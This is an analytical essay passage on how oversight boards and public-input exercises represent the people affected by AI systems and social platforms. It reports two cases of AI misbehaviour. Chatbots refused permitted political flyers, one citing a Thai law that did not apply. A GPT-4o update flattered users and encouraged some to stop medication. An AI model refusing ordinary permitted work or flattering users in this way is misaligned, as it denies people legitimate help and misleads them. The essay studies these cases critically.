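In July 2026 Meta's Oversight Board published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study of ten large language models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Of these companies, only Meta had ever agreed to answer to the Board, and only for its social-media platforms. Researchers asked the models to write flyers and poems attacking leaders and governments in five places that restrict political speech (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that permit it (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused 34 percent of the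 requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of the others.

The researchers sent their requests from Australia, where no law forbids insulting the king of Thailand. One of Google's models still refused to write a flyer against him, citing Thai law. Other models refused on the grounds of a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. When the researchers asked for opinions instead, the models refused about equally often for both groups of countries. But when they did answer, they were more likely to say that people should not protest against the restrictive governments, often because protest there is dangerous.

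The Board used a small number of prompts and could not tell why the models behaved this way. The bias may come from training data, or companies may have added restrictions on purpose. The Board asked AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, to publish a policy for handling such requests, and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer.

The Board didn't need permission for any of this. Journalists and campaigners often test companies' products, and a company can't reasonably object that it never agreed to be criticised. The Board's recommendations are advice that companies can ignore. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, reported that no company besides Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board.

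The Board would need authority to issue rulings. The study relies on the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, which apply to every company, including those that make AI models. These give the Board a standard that it didn't invent and that the companies can't rewrite. But Amnesty International could apply the same principles to the same models and reach a different conclusion, and the principles don't determine whose conclusion counts.

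A company could accept the Board as its judge by contract. The Oversight Board (2023) has already amended the agreement for the trust that funds it, so that any other party contributing property to the trust commits that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the Board's decisions on individual pieces of content. OpenAI could therefore, in principle, accept the Board's jurisdiction by contributing to the trust. However, the wording suits social media better than chatbots, because a chatbot's refusal to write a flyer leaves no post for the Board to restore. A legislature could also give the Board, or a similar body, a legal role in reviewing such refusals, at least within its own country.

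Neither route would make the Board a representative of the people whose speech is at stake. They include the protester in Brisbane who wants a flyer, and perhaps people in Bangkok who would never dare to ask for one. In *An Export We Don't Want*, his account of the work, Board member Suzor warns that the restrictions limit free expression for all users. He is probably right about these people's interests, but only they can settle whether they want this Board to speak for them, and they could do so after it has spoken.

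### Permission after the fact

The law has long let people approve something that another person did on their behalf without permission. If a friend sells your car while you are abroad, you can ratify the sale when you get home, and it then counts as if you had authorised it from the start. But ratification normally binds you only if you knew the important facts. If your friend hid that the buyer was his brother, you can usually still back out.

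Groups can do something similar. On 5 December 1955, a few dozen Black leaders in Montgomery founded the association that would run the bus boycott and made Martin Luther King its president. Almost none of the city's Black residents had any say in this. That evening, thousands of them gathered at Holt Street Baptist Church, heard the plan, and stood to approve a resolution to continue the boycott. When the mayor falsely announced a settlement the following January, they stayed off the buses. They had shown that they could approve a plan and also ignore a claim that they had agreed to something when they hadn't.

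An AI company's users rarely have an opportunity like that. Suppose the companion chatbot's maker messages every user after the board's first year, asking whether they accept the board as their representative. If 400,000 people answer and 70 percent say yes, that is 280,000 people, or 0.56 percent of the users. Most of them will have read one paragraph about the board, written by the company. They also won't know what would happen if they said no.

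A random sample would give a better estimate of what users think, but the people in it can't give permission for the rest. If 70 percent of patients in a survey say they would agree to an operation, the surgeon still has to ask the next patient. Groups let majorities decide for everyone, but normally under a procedure in which every member could have taken part. Continued use of the product is an even weaker sign of acceptance. People who have never heard of the board may stay because they like the chatbot, or because it has stored three years of their conversations.

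Smaller and better-organised groups could ratify more convincingly. For example, a federation of exiled Thai activists could examine the Board's study, meet, and vote to endorse its recommendations. The Board could then truthfully say that it spoke for the federation's members on this matter, though not for everyone in Thailand. The members could also endorse some recommendations and reject others, and the AI companies would learn more from that than from a general expression of support.

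### What experiments show about acceptance

Full authorization is therefore rare and difficult. It's tempting to settle for acceptance, or perceived legitimacy, instead. Several experiments have measured what produces it.

Christina Pan and colleagues studied perceived legitimacy in content moderation in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022). They showed Facebook users in the United States a series of moderation decisions, each randomly attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Each participant saw more than one kind of decision-maker, so the researchers could compare the same person's reactions. Participants rated expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although earlier work had suggested that juries would do best because they are independent and drawn from the users themselves. Whether participants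 agreed with a decision affected these ratings more than who had made it.

The result about experts should reassure the designers of bodies like the Oversight Board, and perhaps worry advocates of lotteries. But it doesn't show that users would reject a jury, because the participants only read short descriptions. They had never sat on a jury or known anyone who had, and expert panels are more familiar.

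People can rate a body's results well while recognising that they have less of a say in it. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an online experiment with 572 people for *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), comparing decisions by EU politicians, by an AI system, and by both together. Participants saw politicians acting alone as the most open to citizens' participation. But they judged the quality of the process and its results about the same when politicians worked with AI, and tended to see AI on its own as illegitimate.

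Agreement with a decision strongly affects whether people accept it outside Facebook too. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues combined many survey and field experiments and found that a favourable outcome was by far the strongest influence on acceptance. Fair procedures helped, but much less. Older research, which Abiri relies on, emphasises that people more readily accept decisions against them when the authority explains itself and treats them with respect. These findings are compatible, since a good explanation may make an unfavourable decision easier to accept but still much less acceptable than a favourable one.

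Unelected representatives seem to win acceptance in much the same way. *How unelected representatives are reshaping democracy* (de Wilde, Vik and colleagues) summarises a project that surveyed more than 8,000 people about activists such as Greta Thunberg. In one study, activists made people feel better represented by making political statements those people agreed with, and what the activists said mattered more than who they were. Another study, a preregistered experiment in Sweden, Germany, Italy and Romania, found that exposure to activists who share people's views can make those people more satisfied with democracy, particularly if they had voted for parties that did not enter government.

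That benefits those voters, who might otherwise feel that nobody speaks for them. But the people who feel represented may not be the people the activist acts for. One of the project's examples is Carola Rackete, the ship's captain known for rescuing migrants in the Mediterranean. A German voter who admires her may well feel represented when she speaks, but that isn't evidence that the migrants on her ship, who are the affected constituency, feel represented too.

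### Why acceptance is easy to manufacture

Most users know almost nothing about how an oversight board works, but they can see its rulings. If a ruling strikes them as obviously wrong, they have some reason to doubt the board's competence, so judging a body by its results isn't necessarily selfish. But people mostly need legitimate institutions when they disagree, and a board can't settle a dispute if it has authority only over people who like its rulings.

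Acceptance may be a poor measure of the board itself, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 80 percent of the people who agree with a ruling accept the board's authority, but only 40 percent of those who disagree do. If 60 percent of users agree with a typical ruling, overall acceptance is 64 percent. Now suppose the board avoids divisive cases and takes only those where 90 percent of users will agree with it. Acceptance rises to 76 percent, although the board's members, charter and quality of reasoning have not changed. If the board instead protected an unpopular minority and only 40 percent of users agreed with it, acceptance would fall to 56 percent.

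A company can also raise acceptance of a board without lying or changing the board's rulings. It can appoint a well-loved chair, like the imagined board's novelist. It can ask people about the board straight after a popular decision, or ask only users who have won an appeal. It can describe the board as independent without mentioning who wrote the charter. It can also offer no alternative, so that people accept the board because they prefer it to having none.

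Acceptance is still worth having and measuring properly. Users whose complaints the board rejected are the most informative people to ask, so the chatbot company could survey a random sample of them. It could tell them who appoints and pays the board's members, describe at least one realistic alternative, and ask which body they would rather take their next complaint to. An outside researcher should run the survey and publish the result, whatever it is. If most of these users chose the board, that would be good evidence that they saw it as a fair judge of complaints, but it would not entitle the board to tell the company that users had agreed to have their conversations used for training.

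## Which complaints and questions a body takes up

The companion chatbot's board could raise its acceptance just by avoiding divisive cases. Whoever picks the cases has power before any case is argued. If a board hears complaints from only a few people, it will still represent few, even with members from everywhere.

Political scientists call the power to decide which questions a body takes up agenda control. E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that every political organisation lets some conflicts in and keeps others out. Two years later, in *Two Faces of Power*, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described how people can get their way by confining debate to questions that are safe for them. Anyone who studies only the votes will miss this, because the excluded questions never come to a vote. Suppose three carers sit on the board that oversees the hiring tool,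 but the board hears complaints only from the software firm's paying customers. The carers may never get to vote on how the tool treats career gaps, even if they vote on every case the board hears.

### From a report to a ruling

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic fake video, apparently made with AI, of a Labour councillor in Scotland. In it she seemed to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the councillor and one other person reported the video as bullying, but Meta's systems did not give it priority and no human reviewed it. Both people appealed to Meta, and again no human reviewed it. The councillor did not appeal to the Board, but the other person did. Ten months after the video was posted, the Board ordered Meta to remove it.

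The Board found that the bullying rules didn't require removing the video, because they protect politicians less than private people. A majority still ordered its removal because they read it as hate speech against refugees. That may well have been the more important issue, but the Board chose it, which shows that a person who appeals can start a case without controlling what it is about.

Most complaints about Meta's decisions never reach the Oversight Board. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed as hateful conduct, according to the Board's five-year report. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 558,235 appeals to the Board on all subjects for the whole year. Some of the 7 million won their appeals to Meta and had no reason to continue. Others may have given up, never heard of the Board, or missed the deadline, which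 Facebook (2020) originally set at 15 days after a user had exhausted the company's own appeals. Before the Board opened, its co-chair Michael McConnell told Fortune (2020) to expect "hundreds of millions" of requests.

The Oversight Board's *Rulebook* (2024) describes several more filters for the appeals that do arrive. Staff narrow them down using criteria from the Board and its case selection committee, then read through the rest to make a longlist. The committee, a rotating group of Board members, cuts this to a shortlist. Meta's lawyers then see the shortlist and may exclude cases that are ineligible under the bylaws. If Meta reverses its decision on a post after the Board has selected the case, the Board may issue a short "summary" decision instead of a full review with recommendations.

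In 2024 the Oversight Board issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. If only 1 percent of the appeals concerned plain mistakes, there would be about 5,600 mistakes, 86 times the number of decisions. Before the Board existed, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek warned in *Facebook's "Oversight Board"* (2019) that it would hear too few cases to answer demands for fairer treatment of individual users.

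According to *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* (Helfer and Land, 2023), the Board cannot review the ranking of posts in the news feed, political advertising, or Meta's decisions to comply with local law. Someone whose posts go unseen because an algorithm ranks them low therefore cannot appeal that ranking to the Board.

Until 2026 the Board couldn't review the closure of a whole account either, although its own report calls such closures an "ongoing frustration" for users. Constantin's *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) reported that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that people who appealed often had to deal with AI again. The Board now has a pilot scheme for reviewing account closures. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025) reports a Board member saying that Meta would probably refer the first case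 itself. An early account case concerned severe threats of violence against public figures. Another, announced in the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), concerns an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its picture and a racial slur in its name. Both are hard cases about free speech, and the Board used the threats case to raise wider concerns about due process, but they are very different from the complaint of a shopkeeper whose page was removed for no reason she can find.

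### What the Board has heard

The fullest count of the Board's cases, in Chala's *Platform Oversight in Practice* (2026), covers 147 decisions from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 80 came from the Global South (broadly, low- and middle-income countries), 45 from the Global North and 22 from both. By contrast, more than two-thirds of appeals in 2021 came from the Global North, according to figures from Wong and Floridi that Chala cites. The next table compares the regional split of appeals in 2024 with that of the decisions Chala counted.

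| Region | Share of appeals, 2024 | Share of decisions, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 33% | 16% |
| Europe | 25% | 15% |
| Asia and Oceania | 21% | 18% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 12% | 14% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 6% | 12% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3% | 12% |
| More than one region | – | 14% |

If the regional split of appeals was the same every year, an appeal from sub-Saharan Africa was about eight times as likely to lead to a decision as one from the United States or Canada. The comparison is rough because people select their own region when they appeal, and a case about Ethiopia may come from an Ethiopian in Toronto, but the Board has clearly corrected for the regional skew in who complains.

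The decisions mention 65 countries, but 63 percent of those countries appear only once or twice. The United States appears 31 times, and the five most frequently mentioned countries account for about a third of all mentions. East Asia and Oceania together produced five cases.

The Oversight Board's decisions cover a much narrower range of subjects than of places. Three of Meta's rules, on hate speech, dangerous organisations and incitement to violence, account for roughly 70 percent of the decisions that name a rule. Bullying and harassment accounts for three decisions, although it was the largest category of appeals to restore posts in 2024, at 22.3 percent. The Board has since taken up personal abuse more often. In June 2026 it suggested ways to make it easier for ordinary people to report sexualised deepfakes (Moon, 2026, *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*).

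Chala found no significant difference in outcomes by language or by region. Among 72 fully reviewed cases with a clear result, the Board overturned Meta's decision in 64 percent of English-language cases and 73 percent of cases in other languages. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of equal treatment, because a study would need around 400 cases in each group to reliably detect a gap of nine percentage points.

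Language seemed to affect how a case was decided. Meta reversed itself early, leading to a summary decision, in 49 percent of English-language cases and 28 percent of the others, perhaps because its staff can spot mistakes more quickly in English. It is hard to say which group benefits more. An early reversal gives the user an admission of error without a full review. A user whose case gets a full review may wait longer, but receives a reasoned ruling that could change the rule for everyone.

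The difference may also come from how the study classified languages. In 75 of the 147 decisions, the Board didn't state the language of the post, and Chala counted all of these as English. Only 18 of the 93 "English" decisions are therefore definitely about posts in English. About 46 of the 93 were summary decisions, so at least 28 of those give no language. Summary decisions are less detailed and may omit the language more often. If 14 of the 28 were really about posts in other languages, and the full reviews were all classified correctly, the shares of summary decisions would be nearly equal, at about 41 percent for English and 43 percent for other languages. Chala thinks the coding understates differences between languages, which is reasonable if the missing labels are spread evenly across summary decisions and full reviews, but they may not be.

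The collection is also incomplete, since the Board had published more than 200 decisions by the end of 2025. Outsiders cannot examine the hundreds of thousands of appeals that the Board turned down, so Chala can show which cases the Board heard but not whether it passed over better ones.

### What a fair docket would match

The Board's docket, the list of cases it hears, looks unfair to Americans if it should match the number of appeals, but perhaps quite fair if it should match the number of users or the severity of harm. These standards can give very different results. To use invented numbers, suppose the companion chatbot's board can hear 60 cases a year from three regions. "Serious harms" are cases in which someone was badly hurt after the chatbot mishandled a crisis.

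| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 25 million | 15 million |
| Appeals | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Serious harms | 50 | 150 | 300 |
| Cases if the docket matches users | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Cases if it matches appeals | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Cases if it matches serious harms | 6 | 18 | 36 |

Region A's share of the board's docket varies from a tenth to more than half. Its users know how to complain, and the company has told them about the board. In Region C, the chatbot works badly in the local language, so it misses more signs of distress. The appeal form may be hard to read for the same reason.

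Matching appeals lets people decide for themselves what is worth complaining about, but it favors those who have time, confidence and a good internet connection. Matching users nominally treats everyone equally, but it gives no weight to third parties or to how badly anyone was hurt. Severity fits best with Brighouse and Fleurbaey's idea that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. However, a board learns about harm mainly from appeals. If only 10,000 people in Region C appeal, the board may never discover the 300 serious harms there, and will conclude that the region has few problems.

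A sensible board would probably give most of its time to severe harm but also read some appeals at random. A random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of a problem that appears in 1 percent of appeals. Reading 300 appeals is much less work than ruling on them, and if the board published what it found, outsiders could compare the sample with the cases it chose. The sample would leave out people who never appealed, so the board would have to look for them in other ways.

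### Whether the Board avoided the hardest questions

A body can also control its agenda within a case by choosing which question to answer. In *The Meta Oversight Board’s First Term*, Douek credits the Board with real reforms and with exposing decisions Meta used to make in secret. But she argues that it "consistently shied away" from the hardest and most controversial questions before it, the ones Meta had set it up to settle.

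Douek's main example is international human rights law. The Board says it judges Meta's rules by this law, which states wrote to restrain governments. A government can imprison people for an insult, while a company that removes one mostly denies them an audience. So someone has to explain how far the same limits should apply to a company, and Douek thinks the Board almost entirely failed to. She argues that it preferred simple rulings its members could agree on because it wants influence and has power only as long as Meta allows it.

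If Douek is right, even a person whose post the Board restores on narrow grounds doesn't learn whether the rule itself was justified, and neither do thousands of others with similar posts.

The Oversight Board defends its selection by saying that it picks cases for their wide effect. Its *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024) calls for cases that set precedents, matter to public debate, affect "a substantial number of people", and come from varied places and languages. A case about a cartoon of police violence in Colombia shows how one complaint can stand for many. A reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of forbidden images, and Meta's software then removed it whenever anyone posted it. Such mistakes can affect thousands or even millions of posts, so it makes sense to choose a case like this over one about a single post.

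This answers the complaint about numbers well, because with 65 decisions a year the Board would help hardly anyone if it chose cases only to do justice to the person who appealed. It answers Douek less well, because a case can affect millions of people and still end in a ruling that avoids the difficult question. On human rights law, the Board replies that it has done more than anyone in any industry to work out what companies owe, though it admits that this takes "a degree of interpretation and imagination". Its members also sometimes make their disagreements public. In the case of the Scottish councillor, one minority denied that the video was hate speech, and two other minorities disagreed with the majority, in opposite directions, about whether labelling it would have been enough.

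When a body chooses cases by how many people they affect, a fault that badly hurts 300 speakers of a small language will tend to lose out to one that mildly annoys ten million people. The Oversight Board's strategic priorities, which also guide its choices, offset this somewhat by naming marginalised groups and people caught up in conflicts. *Strategic Priorities* says the list reflects the most important issues in the appeals the Board receives, but the Board decides what counts as important. In 2024 the list included "Treating users fairly", which covered notice, penalties and the handling of appeals. The current list has no such heading and has gained one on young people. Users had no vote on the change, and an ordinary complaint about an unexplained penalty now has to fit under another heading, such as automation.

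A body can instead agree to hear every eligible dispute. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and social media platforms under EU law, received nearly 10,000 disputes in its first ten months, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). More than 3,300 were within its scope. It decided more than 1,500, or roughly 15 percent of all those it received, compared with about 0.01 percent at the Board. But the Centre needs the platforms' cooperation. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, the platforms could not or would not supply the content it needed to make a decision.

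### Reports from people who cannot bring a case

Even a body that heard every appeal would miss people who don't know they have grounds to appeal. Meta's "cross-check" programme gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal, and some of those users escaped penalties altogether. Ordinary users couldn't complain of unequal treatment because they didn't know about the programme. The Oversight Board investigated only after a whistleblower revealed it.

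Many harms from AI systems are as hard for the people affected to notice as the hiring tool's penalty for career gaps. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find them. It starts with an update that OpenAI made in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users posted examples of the chatbot flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after complaints began. The complaints worked because the fault affected almost everyone and made for funny or alarming posts, but complaints about a dull fault that affects only a few people won't spread on social media.

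Aggregated individual reporting would collect such complaints deliberately. People report specific experiences with one system, an administrator combines the reports over time to see how the system behaves, and certain patterns trigger action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a charity or a government agency. The approach is modelled on the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, but an unusually high number of reports leads officials to investigate.

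This differs from existing databases of AI incidents, which mostly gather news stories about many different systems. It also differs from schemes that pay people to find individual faults, because the administrator looks for a pattern across reports rather than only fixing them one by one. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. They have studied an application in health care, in which a hospital system collects staff reports about a tool that writes appointment notes. Such reports might reveal, for instance, that the tool tends to make mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule.

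A reporting scheme could help the carers whom the hiring tool marks down by showing a pattern that an appeal can't. Suppose a carers' charity invites all 5,000 applicants to report rejections that seem unfair and to say whether they have a gap in their work history. Reports come from 60 of the 1,000 applicants with gaps (6 percent) and 80 of the other 4,000 (2 percent). This threefold difference gives the charity a reason to demand the agency's records. None of the 60 needs to know about the others, cite a rule the firm has broken or exhaust the firm's own appeals.

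A threefold difference in reports is only a reason to look, because carers may have heard about the scheme from the charity and so be three times as likely to report the same treatment. Reports can be skewed in the same way as the Board's appeals. A reporting scheme could still draw in more people, because a short report takes less effort than a formal appeal, and a friend or relative could be allowed to send one. But it wouldn't reach the people in the agency's old files, who don't know about the tool. Someone would have to examine those files, without waiting for a complaint, to find out what happened to them.

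The administrator also controls the agenda, since it decides who may report, how to group the reports and how many should trigger action. A developer that runs its own scheme can set the threshold so high that reports never reach it. An oversight board could make this harder by having an outsider collect the reports and by committing to open a case whenever they pass a published threshold. The 60 carers could then put career gaps on the board's agenda even if the firm and most board members would rather discuss something else.

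## How public-input exercises turn views into rules

While a reporting scheme collects complaints about what a system has done to people, a public-input exercise asks people how a system should behave, often before it has affected them. The organisers must then turn thousands of answers into a rule that staff or a computer can apply, usually in seven steps that each involve a choice.

| Step | What someone has to decide | Who usually decides |
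|---|---|---|
| Framing | Which questions to ask | The company or government |
| Recruiting | Whom to invite, and in which languages | The organisers or a survey firm |
| Informing | What participants read or hear first | The organisers, sometimes with outside experts |
| Collecting | Whether people vote, rank, write or discuss | The organisers |
| Aggregating | How to count the answers | Researchers |
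| Translating | How to word the rule or train the model | Staff, increasingly with a language model |
| Reporting back | What to adopt and what to explain | The company or government |

Participants decide what to say, but they rarely control any of the steps that turn their views into rules. An exercise can therefore have a highly representative sample and still produce a rule that participants would not recognise as reflecting what they said.

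### Choosing the questions and the people

A company seeking public input can decide a lot through its choice of questions. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company compared its Model Spec, a public document about how it wants its models to behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants read invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices, but did not review the Spec itself. OpenAI had built the requests around a dozen principles already in the Spec. A novelist who mainly objected to AI companies training on her books could have said how a chatbot should discuss basic income, but would have had no obvious place to raise that objection.

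Organisers can also let participants choose the topics. In 2023 OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,000 Americans, whose answers set the agenda for a later online forum, according to a speech archived by PDIS, a digital-innovation team in Taiwan's government. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran with the same non-profit that year, participants wrote many of the proposals. About 1,000 American adults used Pol.is, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, as Saffron Huang and colleagues reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The organisers still wrote the first statements and removed later ones they considered hateful, irrelevant or repetitive.

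A large international sample may include few people from each country. The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations about AI. Its *Democracy and AI* reports six rounds in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries, and calls the results the world's "most representative signal of what people actually want" from AI. The rounds averaged about 1,700 people each. If each round had covered 70 countries evenly, it would have included about 24 people from each, and a percentage based on 24 people can easily be off by 20 points. The Dialogues may be good for finding concerns that many countries share, but they provide little evidence of what people in a particular country, such as Kenya, want.

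OpenAI's sample left out ChatGPT users who could not read English, although participants could explain their choices in their own language. About a third of the participants lived in the United States.

### Informing people and collecting their views

OpenAI's participants judged each request on its own. The company acknowledges that people could rank answers about erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk that some users would come to depend on the chatbot. The exercise recorded people's first reactions to particular answers. Those reactions help identify answers that many people dislike, but they are less useful for setting a policy whose effects can't be seen in any single answer.

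Deliberative forums give participants more information. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several with Meta. Participants read a briefing, talk in small online groups and question experts. They fill in the same questionnaire before and after, so the organisers can see which opinions changed. A 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality had more than 6,000 participants from 32 countries. A 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most of the 2023 participants accepted a chatbot using someone's past conversations to improve its answers, provided the person knew.

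Whoever writes the briefing has a lot of influence over such a result. The companion chatbot's maker could truthfully describe its memory either as a feature that saves users from repeating themselves or as a permanent file of what people say when they are lonely. Participants might deliberate well in both cases but reach different conclusions depending on which description they were given.

Kris Rose, a former Meta employee, writes in Tech Policy Press that these forums have since grown into a consortium of companies that asks people around the world how to design AI. Sharing a forum makes it harder for one company to tailor the briefing to its own product, though the companies may still want to leave the same things out of it.

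The Global Dialogues use AI to guide discussions and translate between languages. In 2025, 58 percent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. This could reflect a low opinion of local politicians as much as support for giving AI more authority, which is how a company might read it. Only 28 percent thought that an AI system should break the rules or overrule the authorities when it predicts that doing so would produce a better result.

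### Two ways to count the same votes

Collective Constitutional AI selected statements using a score called group-aware consensus, rather than simply adopting the most popular ones. The score is higher for statements that people with different opinions accept. To calculate it, software sorts participants into groups by how similarly they vote, finds the share of each group that agrees with a statement, and multiplies those shares together.

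Suppose 100 users of the companion chatbot vote on statements about its memory, and the software sorts the users into a group of 70 who mostly want convenience and a group of 30 who mostly want privacy.

| Statement | Convenience group (70) | Privacy group (30) | All users | Group-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Remember conversations unless the user objects | 63 agree (90%) | 6 agree (20%) | 69% | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 |
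| B: Ask the user before remembering anything | 42 agree (60%) | 21 agree (70%) | 63% | 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 |

If the company adopts the statement with the larger majority, A wins by 69 percent to 63. Under the group-aware score, B wins easily, because most people in both groups agree with it. Pol.is also adds one to each group's count of agreements and two to its count of votes, so that a statement with only a couple of votes can't get a perfect score. This changes the scores to about 0.19 for A and 0.41 for B.

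The argument for the score is that 70 people who all want the same thing shouldn't be able to ignore 30 who would hate it. But the score depends on how the organisers define the groups. Suppose they sorted the same users by sex instead, and men and women supported each statement at the same rate. A would then score 0.69 × 0.69, or 0.48, B would score 0.40, and A would win again.

The score also does little for very small groups. Five blind users among the 100 probably wouldn't vote differently enough from everyone else to form a group, so a statement that matters only to them would depend on what the other 95 thought of it. And when the groups can't agree on a question, no statement about it scores well. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI disagreed, for instance, about whether AI should put individual liberty or collective welfare first. If an exercise leaves out such a question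 for that reason, the company still has to answer it, and can do so without public input.

### Turning the result into a rule

Anthropic trains models on instructions that compare two answers, so its researchers merged similar high-scoring statements and rewrote them in the form "Choose the response that...". About half of the ideas in this public constitution matched ideas in Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on balanced information and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models were about equally capable, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

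OpenAI had a harder task because its participants had ranked answers without proposing rules for the Spec. It asked a reasoning model to rank the same answers by applying the Spec, and the model's rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. The biggest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, which is rather vague. OpenAI notes that the model had been trained on human preference data, which probably affected its interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the Spec.

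OpenAI then tried two ways of drafting changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and wrote proposals. The researcher could infer, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. A researcher can't read a million people's explanations, though, so larger exercises will have to rely more on the automated method.

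*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same participants, shows how a summary can hide disagreement. In the original study, people had also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. The researchers published about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 requests, along with a short version that has at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per request. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the full list includes a criterion that the chatbot should take a clear, one-sided position, but under the short version it should present thorough pros and cons. Most participants probably wanted the pros and cons, but anyone who trained a model on the short version would not learn that somebody had disagreed. The researchers acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

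The scoring of the full list also favours ready-made criteria over new ones. Each criterion's score is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants rated six ready-made criteria per request, but only the participant who wrote a new criterion rated it. A new criterion that its writer rates 10 therefore scores 10, while a ready-made one that 16 people rate 6 on average scores 12, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. New criteria get less weight because nobody else had a chance to consider them, although there are good reasons to give more weight to criteria that more people have considered.

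Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 982 people, including 297 who hadn't taken part before. These people preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The scores predicted the crowd's overall ranking better, matching it on about three-quarters of comparisons. So a rule can represent a crowd fairly well but still predict poorly what any one person in it wants.

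Some people asked for their views may have no preference. In Montréal, 30 community organisations spent two years helping to develop criteria for inclusive public spaces. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, used these criteria to retrain an image generator. Residents then compared its pictures with those of the original model. They favoured the retrained model in 700 of 2,100 judgements, favoured the original in 300 and were neutral in 1,100. An organiser could truthfully report that the retrained model won 70 percent of the comparisons where residents chose a winner, or that residents preferred it only a third of the time. Mushkani argues that a city should treat the neutral answers as a reason for more discussion, rather than force them into a score.

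### What changed in the products

Anthropic said in its model card for Claude 3, a technical report released with the model in March 2024, that it had drawn on Collective Constitutional AI to add a principle on respecting disability rights. The public's constitution had stressed disability rights more than Anthropic's own. Most of the public's other proposals affected a research model but, as far as outsiders can tell, not a product.

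OpenAI published both the requests it accepted and those it turned down. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary of the results, reports that the company clarified its rules to allow political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic. Participants showed substantial support for allowing more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because someone could use it to target voters individually on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI deferred that change, saying it needed more research and product development.

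Less than two months later, in October, OpenAI said that it would allow erotica after all. When critics objected, its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). OpenAI had the opinions of about 1,000 people, but nothing suggests that they prompted the decision. According to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), Altman announced the feature amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. By March 2026 the company was retreating from it, after technical problems in testing and a decision to concentrate on business customers. After deferring the participants' proposal in August, OpenAI made both of these changes without consulting them again, as far as the public record shows.

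OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback is one of four regular sources of changes, alongside problems found inside the company, new policies and new products. The company says it has made many changes in response to public feedback. But it said in 2025 that it was less likely to adopt proposals that affected the Spec's highest-ranking rules, which users can't override, so participants had the least influence over those rules.

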